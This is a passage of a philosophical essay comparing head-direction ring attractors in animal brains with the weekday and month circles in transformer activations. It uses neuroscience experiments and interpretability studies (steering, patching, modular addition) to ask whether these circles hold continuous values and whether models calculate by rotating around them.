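The 1990 claim about heading doesn't look like a guess, because recordings from different parts of the floor had already ruled out the obvious rival explanation. It would have been a guess if neuroscientists had needed evidence of an attractor to be entitled to it, so this counts against one version of the second view.

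However, the dates don't settle whether heading content *depends* on an attractor. People could identify water long before they knew what it was made of. A defender of the second view can say that the rat's network always had its feedback, and that the tuning curves were good evidence of content because only a network with that feedback would produce them in a brain. The 1990 findings even include hints of the feedback, in the pairs of cells that shifted together. So the history shows which evidence was enough to persuade careful people. To find out what the content depends on, we have to ask what they could still have claimed if the attractor, or something else, had been missing.

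Bechtel objected to Egan that claims about representation guide the search for a mechanism. He makes his case from the history of place-cell research in *Investigating neural representations* (2014). On his account, neuroscientists spend years revising such a claim and working out what it commits them to. He compares these claims to claims of identity in science. Once a field has grown up around one, its scientists would find it perverse to say they had found only a correlation.

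In a discussion that Bechtel quotes, Ranck warned that a neuron's firing might signal the level of some substance in the blood, form part of an internal timing mechanism, or mean nothing outside its network. He held that a correlation with behaviour wasn't enough, and that researchers had to know a region's inputs and outputs and how it transformed one into the other.

The claim that the cells carry heading guided research. If it is true, the cells need a signal about turns, and something has to keep them active when there is nothing to see. Asking how this happens led to the ring models, which included rotation cells that researchers later found in flies. Wrong ideas can also lead to good experiments, so this is weak evidence that the claim is true. The evidence is stronger where the claim led to a prediction that could have failed, such as how the cells would behave in darkness.

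### Darkness, and a bump in a fly

The lights in the cylinder stayed on after the card was removed. Later work found that mammalian head-direction cells keep firing in darkness and that the animal's own movements still update them. Bechtel notes a 1995 study in which, without visual cues, the preferred directions of head-direction cells and the firing fields of place cells often rotated unpredictably but together. The head-direction cells therefore kept their order relative to one another while their alignment with the room changed.

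Researchers recording from rats could see only a few of the cells at a time, but in a fruit fly they could watch the whole ring. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman held a fly's head still while it walked on a ball, and used the ball's rotation to turn a virtual scene around the fly. They imaged neurons whose branches tile a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. According to the review *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, the structure divides into 16 wedges, about five or six of which lit up together. This bump of activity followed the landmarks when there were any, and otherwise tracked the fly's own movements.

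*Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes the bump as the direction of the most salient visual cue rather than as heading. The two are hard to separate in this set-up because the virtual scene only rotates. If the fly turns 30° to the left, a bar that was straight ahead is now 30° to its right, so the bar's direction and the fly's heading always change by the same amount. The rat in the cylinder could walk from one side to the other, which changed the card's direction but not the rat's heading. The fly on the ball can't do this, because walking forward doesn't bring it closer to anything in the scene.

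A state that tracks a distant enough landmark works as well as a compass, because the landmark lies in the same direction from everywhere. The fly's bump also persists in darkness, when there is no bar to respond to. But although the evidence about the circuit is better in the fly, the evidence separating heading from landmark direction is better in the rat.

Kim and colleagues supplied the best evidence about the circuit. They used flies flying on a tether, with a light-sensitive protein in the neurons of the ring. While a bump sat at one place, they shone a laser on another place to force a second bump to form there. The original bump faded away. When they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled at a normal size and either stayed where it was for several seconds or drifted slowly away.

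Kim and colleagues tested two ways to explain this without a ring attractor. One explanation was that the new bump only cut off the sensory input feeding the old one. To test this, they lit two places at once, keeping the laser power constant at the first and raising it at the second. Above some threshold, activity at the second place always suppressed activity at the first, although the laser was still driving the first, which points to the cells inhibiting each other. The other explanation was that the cells formed a simple winner-take-all circuit, in which any cell can win next. In that case the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away, but it drifted to neighbouring places, as the ring model predicts.

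In these flying flies, the bump persisted in darkness but seldom followed the fly's attempts to turn, although it does in walking flies. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tether deprived the flies of feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. They still called the ring a representation of heading, even though it held its value without adding up turns. These two properties therefore don't always occur together.

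### Finding the ring without knowing the heading

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured the animal's direction and looked for activity that matched it. In *The population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit* (January 2019), Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues instead started with the activity of the mammalian head-direction circuit and asked what shape it had. Without using the measured heading, they found that the population's activity lay along a one-dimensional ring and could then read a value off the ring.

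The ring was present in REM sleep as well as in waking. This is the best evidence for the first two claims, that there is one variable and that it is an angle. A loop that came only from the layout of the surroundings should disappear once the animal shuts its eyes and lies still, so a ring that lasts into sleep must come from something inside the brain.

But a sleeping animal's neural activity doesn't show that the angle is the direction of its head. During REM sleep, the bump of activity moves while the head stays still. We call its positions headings because the same cells track head direction when the animal is awake. An analyst with only the sleep recordings could tell that the brain contained a circular variable, but not what it represented.

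Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the dimension and shape of such a manifold match those of the variable it represents. Both match for heading, but the torus of grid-cell activity is a counterexample for shape. Gardner and colleagues, in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), found that this torus persists across environments and from waking to sleep.

However, the grid pattern's anchor can change. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* describes 17 mice that had learned to leave a home base, find a lever somewhere in an arena, press it and return for food, sometimes in complete darkness. The grid cells tracked the mouse's movement accurately while switching from one frame of reference to another. So a stable internal structure does not determine which places its states stand for. Similarly, the head-direction cells kept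 their order when the card was gone and their reference had moved.

### Wiring

The best evidence that the head-direction signal is about heading comes from the rat, where the evidence about how the signal works is weakest. Researchers have mapped the wiring of the fly's compass, but nobody has been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells, as Noorman and colleagues noted in 2024. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reported that scientists weren't sure where in the rat's brain the ring attractor cells would be.

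A plot of activity can miss much of a circuit's structure, as work on zebrafish shows. In the fly, the rotation cells that push the bump one way or the other form two rings, separate from the ring that holds the heading. In zebrafish, researchers had found only one ring, and theorists had explained how a single ring could work if the turning signal directly changed the strength of the connections. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, argue that zebrafish also have three rings, mixed together in the same tissue.

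Their reasoning starts from the fact that cells which push the bump to one side have to fire more during turns to that side. They describe the activity of each cell as a sum:

$$\text{activity} = \beta_{|\omega|}\,|\omega| + \beta_{\omega}\,\omega + \beta_{\theta}\cos(\Delta\theta) + c_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed of turning, positive for anticlockwise turns and negative for clockwise ones, $\Delta\theta$ is the angle between the heading and the cell's preferred direction, $c_0$ is the cell's baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If a cell has $\beta_{|\omega|} = 0.5$ and $\beta_{\omega} = 0.3$, an anticlockwise turn at speed 1 adds 0.8 to its activity, and a clockwise turn at the same speed adds 0.2. A cell with the same $\beta_{|\omega|}$ but $\beta_{\omega} = 0$ gains 0.5 either way, so it can't push the bump to one side. If the turning signal acted only on the connections,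 nearly all the cells should have $\beta_{\omega} = 0$.

Mei and colleagues first tried the method on 14 flies, where the right answer is known from the anatomy. When it assigned a recording to one of the two pushing rings, it was right about 80 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. They then applied it to 27 zebrafish, where about 34 per cent of the head-direction cells preferred clockwise turns, 33 per cent preferred anticlockwise turns, and the rest had no clear preference. They also proved that the bumps on all three rings can overlap perfectly, leaving the cells' turning preferences as the only sign that there is more than one ring.

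This is an inference from how cells respond, and nobody has yet traced the wiring it predicts. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that signals from neighbouring cells may have leaked into their measurements, and that a more elaborate single-ring theory could produce the same preferences. Which theory is right hardly matters for the question of content, because the bump stands for the same heading on either one. Researchers kept the claim about heading when their view of the mechanism changed, as they had for decades while the mechanism was unknown.

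### Use and error

Kim and colleagues forced the fly's bump to a new place and saw no significant change in its behaviour. This is odd if the bump is the fly's sense of direction, but the flies were in darkness with nothing to steer towards, so they may have had no reason to correct their course. To find out whether an animal uses the signal, researchers have to give it something to steer towards.

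Bechtel describes a 1997 maze experiment by Paul Dudchenko and Taube in which rats had to make the right choice for a reward. The head-direction cells typically rotated their preferred directions, and the rats chose correctly only when the cells had done so. The match is striking, but the cells and the rats' choices could both have been following the landmark without either affecting the other. A 2001 study from the same laboratory found a less consistent relation between the cells and behaviour.

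To remove this doubt, experimenters have to disturb the signal itself. In *The Head-Direction Signal Plays a Functional Role as a Neural Compass during Navigation* (2017), Butler and colleagues inhibited a brainstem region that helps supply the rat's head-direction system with information about turns. In darkness, the head-direction cells became unstable, and rats trying to return home set off in wrong directions. The size of their errors matched the size of the instability. In *A neural heading signal guides goal-directed navigation* (2019), Green and colleagues artificially moved the bump in flies that were keeping a steady course, and the flies turned in the direction that would bring it back.

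The fly experiment is the most telling of these because the fly's surroundings hadn't changed, yet it behaved as if it had veered off course. That is easy to explain if the rest of the brain gets the fly's heading from the bump's position, and hard to explain if the bump is a by-product. *Coordination through Inhibition* adds that parts of the fly's circuit play different roles in behaviour. When walking flies had to remember a direction, disrupting the subcircuit that stabilises the bump impaired them in a different way from disrupting the one that moves it.

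The same experiments support the claim that the signal can be wrong. When somebody displaces the signal, it misleads the rat, which sets off in the wrong direction, so the signal is doing badly at something. Errors also occur without interference. *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* reports that about a quarter of certain hippocampal cells in mice were tuned to direction around the lever in a task like the one described above. In about a quarter of those, the firing on a single trial predicted which way the mouse would head for home. The longer the mouse had searched in the dark, the more the firing direction varied, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in adding up turns. These aren't head-direction cells, but they seem to inherit the same kind of error.

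Some experiments produce such errors by design. The zebrafish in Mei and colleagues' data couldn't move, and the researchers inferred its turns from its attempts to flick its tail. The bump rotated while the fish stayed still, so if the bump represented the fish's actual heading, it was wrong nearly all the time. Researchers instead take the bump to be right about where the fish would have been facing if it had been free to move, which already assumes a view of what the circuit is for.

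### Taking away one property at a time

The ring sustains its own activity, performs path integration, is coupled to the senses and has an evolved function. Suppose the head-direction cells had lacked each of these features in turn.

If the cells recorded in the cylinder had lacked self-maintaining dynamics, they might have copied a signal from elsewhere in the brain, and all the 1990 findings could have been the same. Researchers would have had to withdraw the claim that this population holds the heading by itself and look elsewhere for whatever keeps the ring going in sleep, but they would have had no reason to stop saying that the cells signal heading. In Mei and colleagues' model of the zebrafish, the ring of cells without a turning preference is such a copy. It gets its bump from the other two rings and does not help sustain it, yet its cells indicate the fish's heading as well as any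 others.

A defender of the second view may answer that a copy gets its content from the ring it copies. But a heading signal doesn't have to come from an attractor. Some insects find their direction from the polarisation of light in the sky. If a cell passed on the current reading of that compass and had no memory, we would still say that it signalled which way the insect was facing, even though it couldn't do so in the dark.

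The tethered flies came close to losing path integration. A bump that persists in the dark but doesn't follow turns is at best a record of the last heading the animal saw, and finding one would mean withdrawing the claim that the ring tracks *current* heading without outside help. In a lit room, with landmarks to correct it, the bump could still be about current heading, and an animal that relied on it would usually be right.

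Sensory coupling is different, because without it we could not claim that the ring represents heading. A ring cut off from the eyes and inner ear could still have a single bump and an orderly circle of states, as it does in REM sleep, so we could still claim that there is one variable and that it is an angle. But we would have no more reason to call that angle heading than time of day. If the animal lost only its landmarks, the bump would still show roughly how far it had turned from some starting direction, as it does in the dark.

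But coupling isn't sufficient, since a cell that detects the white card is also coupled to the senses. Researchers singled out heading from the other things that influence the cells by finding that the preferred directions stay parallel across the floor. This finding corresponds to none of the four properties. It concerns what the state doesn't depend on, and researchers could look for the same sort of fact in a system without an attractor, a body or a past.

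None of these experiments directly tested evolved function. The results with the card, the cylinder and the tuning curves would have supported the same reading in the rat that lightning assembled in a swamp, which has no evolutionary history. The best evidence for an evolved function is indirect. The lineages of flies and zebrafish separated at least 550 million years ago, and if Mei and colleagues are right, each evolved a compass with three rings. Such convergence is hard to explain unless keeping track of heading was useful to both.

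Without that history, it would be hardest to defend the claim that the ring can be *wrong*. Learning can also give a state a function, so it might replace that history, but nothing seems able to replace coupling to the world.

On this account, the attractor is needed to claim that the brain maintains a heading signal, but not to claim that the cells represent heading. Researchers could test this by disabling the feedback among a rat's head-direction cells while keeping their visual input, so that each cell still fired at its preferred direction in a familiar, lit room. If the rat got lost only in the dark, the account would hold. If it also got lost in the light, even though every cell still fired at the right direction, then the circuits that read the signal must depend on something that only the feedback provides. There would then be a much stronger case that the attractor dynamics are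 part of what makes the activity a representation of heading.

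## Whether a transformer's circle holds a continuous value

When a rat stops with its head 17° from north, the activity bump in its head-direction ring can stop at 17° too. An ideal ring attractor holds any angle and corrects distortions of its bump. A plot of weekday activations doesn't show that a transformer's circle can do either. It shows seven clusters of points in calendar order, and a researcher draws the circle through them. The transformer might represent only those seven positions, with no values between them.

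If the weekday circle is like the knob, a point between Monday and Tuesday should stand for something, such as Monday evening, and some texts should put the model's state there. If it is like the switch, points between the days stand for nothing.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

In Engels and colleagues' plots, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. To see whether anything could fill the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations from layer 30, near the end of the model. The early version of each day lay slightly towards the previous day, and the late version slightly towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

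Their plots show where the states lie, but not whether the model uses a position between two days. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) by steering, or changing a model's activations during a run to see how its later computation and output change. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" For each of the seven answers, they averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with that answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved the model's state along it from one day to another.

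When the researchers moved the state along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability shifted gradually from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and then to Thursday. When they moved it in a straight line across the inside of the circle, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs strayed from those the model gives without interference by a total of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line.

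To compare outputs, they used a standard distance between two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

An output that is certain of Monday is at distance 1 from one that is certain of Tuesday, and an output that splits its probability evenly between the two is 0.54 from each. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the corresponding curve of outputs, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations. But these comparisons were between the days themselves, so the evidence about points between days comes from the steering.

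### Early and late steering

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, point out that layer 28 is very close to the output, where it is easy to get smooth changes in the model's answers. Suppose one state makes Monday 99 times as probable as Tuesday, and another does the reverse. The last steps of a transformer turn a state into probabilities so that the logarithm of this ratio changes roughly in proportion to the change in the state. A quarter of the way from the first state to the second, Monday would be about ten times as probable as Tuesday, and halfway they would be equally probable. The output would therefore change smoothly even if the model had stored the days as seven unrelated answers.

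A change to an early layer, by contrast, has to pass through most of the model's computation. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", after which the model has little reason to name a day. They changed the activation of the weekday token at layer 2 to

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ is the average activation for the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the fitted curve. If $u$ is Tuesday's position, the formula swaps Monday for Tuesday and keeps whatever else the vector carries. If $u$ is halfway between the two, it produces a state that lies between the days.

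They then recorded the model's state and output at the end of the sentence. As the weekday token moved from Monday toward Tuesday, both changed little at first, then rapidly partway there, and then settled again. These steps became sharper with every layer the change passed through.

The researchers also measured the effect of very small changes at each position. In Llama, a small change along the curve had 3.71 times as much effect between the days as at a day. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral 7B but only 1.34 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. In Llama and Mistral, the regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

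When they tried the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the weekday token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced smooth changes. The two interventions differ in token as well as layer. The researchers could hardly have steered the answer position at layer 2, because the model hasn't yet computed the answer there, and steering that position had no effect before about layer 18.

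The steps might appear only because the model has seven separate words for the days. Gupta and colleagues tested this by removing the weekday names from the output before measuring how much it changed. The effect shrank, but the seven-fold pattern remained. They still don't treat low sensitivity as proof of discrete states, because nobody fully understands what causes it. Their better evidence comes from looking for inputs that would put the model's state between two days.

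### What might fill the gaps

Time of day is the obvious candidate for a continuous value. If the circle represented the whole week continuously, each day would take up about 51° and each hour about 2°, so the hours of Monday would spread about 26° on either side of Monday's centre. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined 22 clock times with each of the seven days. Early times shifted the weekday's state towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the state by similar amounts.

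The model represents the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle, where 99.8 per cent of the variation between clock times lay. The researchers then used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model has to continue with an hour. Moving the weekday's state up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than a minute and a half. An equally large change in the off-circle direction that separates late times from early ones moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, or 1.8 hours earlier when reversed. This is good evidence that the rest of the model doesn't use the position on the circle to determine the time of day.

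The gaps might instead stand for uncertainty about the day. For example, a state between Monday and Tuesday could express that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences of this kind, with varying degrees of confidence and days one, two or three apart. As the sentences became less certain, the state moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the circle, rather than around it towards the other day. For days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius when the sentence gave both days equal weight. Once a sentence favoured the other day, between 76 and 95 per cent of the states lay along that day's spoke. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

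Finally, the researchers looked at ordinary writing, using nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. The states for any one day were scattered, typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average, so many seemed to lie in the gaps between days. For each excerpt, they replaced the last word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven states. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven clusters appeared. The text before the day had mostly moved all seven states together and had barely turned the circle.

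A token's state can reflect only the words up to that point. The excerpts stopped at the weekday, so this test would miss anything that follows it, as in "Monday night". But the clock times in the other experiment came before the day, and they didn't fill the gaps either.

### Activation plateaus

Low sensitivity around typical states isn't limited to weekdays. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a similar pattern when researchers gradually turn the activations for one text into those for another. For most of the way, the later layers hardly respond (these flat stretches are the plateaus), and then their state changes suddenly.

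Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that stable regions are absent from models with random weights and form during training. Their boundaries are sharper after more training and in larger models. Texts with different meanings tend to fall in different regions. A path between the activations for two texts usually crosses a single boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual neurons switch on or off along the way.

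The latest evidence suggests that a transformer's layers correct disturbed states. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) traced circles in activation space through activations from real text. They sent every point on a circle through several layers and measured where the points crowded together and where they spread apart. The points crowded together around real activations, and there was usually a barrier between two real activations where the points spread apart. There was usually no barrier between two artificial activations with similar overall statistics.

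Artificial activations also became more like real ones as they passed through the model. Real activations typically grow a little longer at each layer, but the artificial ones that most resembled them tended to shrink at first. After several more layers, the growth of these artificial activations approached the normal rate.

These findings resemble what an attractor does, since a small disturbance has less and less effect. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so to reduce a disturbance $\delta_l$ it has to add something that points against it:

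$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + J_l\,\delta_l$$

Here $J_l$ describes how a small change in layer $l$'s input changes what the layer adds to the residual stream. If every layer cancelled a tenth of the disturbance reaching it, about 6 per cent of a disturbance introduced at layer 2 would remain at layer 28.

However, the plateaus around the weekdays differ from a ring attractor, which corrects only disturbances that push the state off the ring. In Llama, the difference between the days and the gaps between them was largest for nudges along the circle. If the state for Monday moves slightly towards Tuesday, the later layers treat it much as if it were still at Monday. Several separate stable points, each drawing in nearby states, would behave this way.

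Plateaus also don't hold a state over time as the head-direction ring does, because each layer acts only once on a token's vector. Gupta and colleagues looked for the weekday circle at the tokens that follow a weekday in web text. Its radius shrank to about a tenth, and the researchers mostly couldn't tell from these later states which day the text had named. The model can still access the weekday's own token through attention, but it doesn't carry a state for the current day from token to token.

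### Few cells and imperfect rings

Having seven preferred positions doesn't show that the weekday circle represents nothing, since real neural rings may have preferred positions too. A ring attractor that holds every angle exactly is a mathematical ideal, and the fly's compass has far fewer groups of cells than theorists thought it would need to approximate that ideal.

Noorman and colleagues describe three signs that a ring can hold only certain angles. When the animal stops, the bump of activity should drift to one of a few fixed positions. Slow turns should not move it smoothly, and during faster turns it should speed up and slow down depending on where it is. They looked for these signs in flies walking on a ball in the dark. After a pause, the bump was usually where it had been when the fly stopped, and it did not tend to collect at particular angles. In several flies, it also followed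 turns at a consistent rate all the way around the ring.

Their model shows how easily this could go wrong. In a six-cell version of the ring, the strength of the tuned connections, $J_E$, has to be exactly 12, 4 or 2.4 for the bump to rest at any angle. If it is 3 instead, the ring has six stable angles, 60° apart, with an unstable angle halfway between each pair. Near a stable angle, the bump's distance from it changes at the rate

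$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{J_E}{J_E^*}-1\right) = \frac{1}{0.1}\left(\frac{3}{4}-1\right) = -2.5 \text{ per second}$$

where $J_E^*$ is the next higher of the exact values. A bump that starts 10° from a stable angle is less than 1° away a second later. This ring has much the same layout as the weekday circle, with resting places at the corners of a polygon and tipping points between them.

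An animal with such a ring would have a crude compass that rounded the animal's heading to the nearest 60° whenever it stood still. We would still say that the compass represented heading, and that it was wrong if it settled on north when the animal faced south. So the preferred positions limit how precise a state's content can be, but they don't show that the state has no content.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* that something like this must happen in any real brain, because almost any change to the connections destroys an exact continuous attractor. When they randomly altered a six-cell ring of Noorman and colleagues' type, its continuous loop of resting states collapsed to between 2 and 12 separate points, but the loop survived as a path along which the state moved only slowly. They proved that a large class of continuous attractors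 survives in this way when the change is small enough.

The slower the state drifts, the less the memory can deteriorate in a given time. If the state never drifts faster than 0.5° a second, the average error after ten seconds is at most 5°, however few resting points the ring has. Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to add up turns or to remember a position on a circle. Most of the successful networks had a ring of separate resting points. They worked well for as long as the training task had lasted, but could perform very differently over longer periods.

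The fly's bump can stay between any preferred angles for seconds, which is long enough to steer by. In Llama, by contrast, the later layers pull an intermediate state on the weekday circle towards one of the days by layer 28 of the same forward pass, before the model can base its answer on the intermediate value.

Ságodi and colleagues list four conditions for a memory system to be close to a continuous attractor. Its activity must map smoothly, and almost one to one, onto the values it stores. Its memory must drift slowly, and it must withstand noise in its state and small changes to its dynamics. The weekday circle fails the first condition because equal steps along it don't correspond to equal steps in anything the rest of the model uses.

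This failure is less damaging than it sounds because weekdays are discrete, and a state about Monday doesn't need neighbours a tenth of a day away. The correction along the circle even helps, since it stops a slightly disturbed Monday state from turning into a Tuesday state, whereas a ring attractor has no such protection against drift.

Gupta and colleagues' findings therefore count against the claim that every position on the circle stands for a moment in the week, but not against the weaker claim that a state on the circle is about Monday. On the first view, which bases content on a structure the system uses, any correspondence would match seven states to seven days in the same order, not a curve to the passage of time.

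### Quantities that really are continuous

Testing whether transformers can hold a continuous value requires a quantity with values between its named ones. Wurgaft and colleagues studied one such quantity outside language, in a network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. The activations for the car's position lay along a curve, and moving an activation along the curve made the car climb smoothly in the predicted frames. Moving it in a straight line produced a car that was blurred or whose position was ambiguous. The network is recurrent, but they steered the part that processes each frame, so the experiment doesn't show that recurrence holds the value.

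In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a continuous quantity in a language model. They gave a small version of Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and after about a hundred numbers its predictions for the next one closely followed the bell curve. The activations for bell curves with averages from 300 to 700 lay in order along a smooth curve. The researchers trained a probe to recognise each average, and could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. This would be surprising if the model had stored each value separately.

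They also moved the state from 300 towards 700. Along the curve, the average of the predictions rose while their spread stayed roughly right, but along a straight line they were much too spread out at the halfway point. However, they steered the last layer, so the smoothness could again come from that layer being close to the output. The evidence that the state for 500 lies between those for 300 and 700 because the text calls for 500 is more convincing, and there is no comparable evidence for the weekday circle.

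Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a next step. Hue is a good choice because it forms a closed loop, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, with other hues between any two. Design software represents hues as angles, with red at 0°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°. Researchers could describe hues to a model as angles and ask it to reply with an angle, so that its answers wouldn't be limited to a handful of colour words.

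If the model has a continuous circle for hue, the states for angles between 60° and 120° should fill the arc between yellow and green in order. Steering an early layer to the middle of the arc should make the model answer with something near 90° instead of jumping from 60° to 120°. Phrases unrelated to colour should move the state much less than a change of hue does. Another useful test would be to nudge the state in different directions and follow each nudge through the layers. If the circle works like a ring attractor, a nudge off the circle would fade and a nudge along it would persist.

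If the model instead had plateaus at red, yellow, green and the other common colour words, the fact that weekdays are discrete could no longer explain the steps in the weekday circle. These models might then generally store what they read as discrete plateaus, even when the quantity is continuous.

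## Whether transformers calculate by moving around the circle

A model could calculate with a circle even if only seven positions on it were usable. To find the day three days after Friday, it could start at Friday's position and turn three sevenths of a circle, about 154°, to reach Monday. The brain's ring works similarly, since a turning signal moves the activity bump by an angle that depends on the signal and not on where the bump started. If transformers answered weekday questions this way, they would be using distances around the circle, as the first view requires.

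### Adding numbers on a circle

Small transformers can learn to calculate by moving around a circle. The evidence comes from modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) recount this research in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In 2022, Liu and colleagues discovered that one-layer transformers solve new modular addition problems once they have learned to arrange the numbers in circles. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network gets from two numbers to their sum, and Zhong and colleagues named the method the Clock algorithm.

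The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle. It then combines the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the school formulas

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a weekday circle with Monday at 0°, Friday is at 205.7° and "three days" is a turn of 154.3°. Both cosines are −0.90, and the sines are −0.43 and 0.43. The cosine of the sum is 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and its sine is 0.39 − 0.39 = 0, so the answer is at 0°, which is Monday.

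The network goes straight from Friday to Monday just by multiplying and adding, whereas a ring attractor's bump would have to pass through Saturday and Sunday. Adding three days is still the same turn from every starting day, so the Clock algorithm meets, without feedback, the condition on moves that the eye-movement circuit suggested under the second view.

Zhong and colleagues also found transformers that use the circles differently, with a method they called Pizza. It uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint between 40° and 80° lies in the direction of 60°, and so does the midpoint between 20° and 100°. Both pairs add up to 120°, so a network can get the sum from the midpoint's direction without rotating anything. Two networks with the same circles can therefore calculate differently, and a plot of the circles doesn't show which method a network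 uses.

### Swapping the starting day

These small networks had learned only modular addition. To see whether language models use their circles too, Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has weekday and month circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

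The researchers then changed the starting day inside Mistral and Llama. At the weekday token, they set the position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, so only the circle still indicated a particular day. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

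They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, at a hundred different angles, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. So later layers use the starting day carried by the circle, but this doesn't show that they calculate by moving around it. A model that matched the angle to one of seven days and then looked up the answer in a table would respond to these changes in the same way.

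Mistral's mistakes suggest that neighbouring answers are close together at some stage of the calculation. In the published list, 13 of its 18 wrong weekdays were exactly one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were exactly one month too early. But a model that counted along a number line could make the same mistakes, because neighbours on a circle are also neighbours on a line.

### Six months after August

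In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced, layer by layer, how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain additions such as "6+8=". They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February, rather than turning August through half a circle.

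The main method was patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. The researchers first searched for the part of the activation, usually 8 of its 4,096 dimensions, that carried a single variable, such as the starting month. If they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, which is two months after October.

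Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting month and the number of months to add could be patched separately at the last token of the question. Each patch changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. After that MLP, patching the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while the answer itself became patchable. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain addition found much the same pattern.

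They then patched between the tasks, copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, and with months the patch produced the expected answer about as often as the model answered such questions correctly without patching. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, the model tended to answer 14. Across the month questions, it never answered with a month, and it gave the expected sum more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

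This second experiment is the best evidence against rotation. On a circle of twelve months, adding up to 3 and adding up to 15 both end at March, so a model that calculated by rotating around the circle would be in the same state after both. Llama 3.1 8B was in different states, because patching them into an addition produced different numbers. When the model answered a question such as "twenty months after October" wrongly, the patch still recovered the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

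Feucht and colleagues also argue from the model's mistakes. A circle has no beginning, so if the model calculated by moving around one, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. For additions of up to twelve months, their figures imply that the model got all 66 questions right when the answer fell within the same year, but only about 52 of the 78 that went past December. This evidence is weaker than the patching, because Llama 3 8B made only one mistake on the 144 month questions asked by Engels and colleagues, who used a different wording and counted only the names of months as answers. The mistakes may therefore depend partly on how the questions are worded and scored.

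Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of those in its MLP, perform most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead cut it only to 86 per cent. The neurons that matter for months and weekdays are all among the 28.

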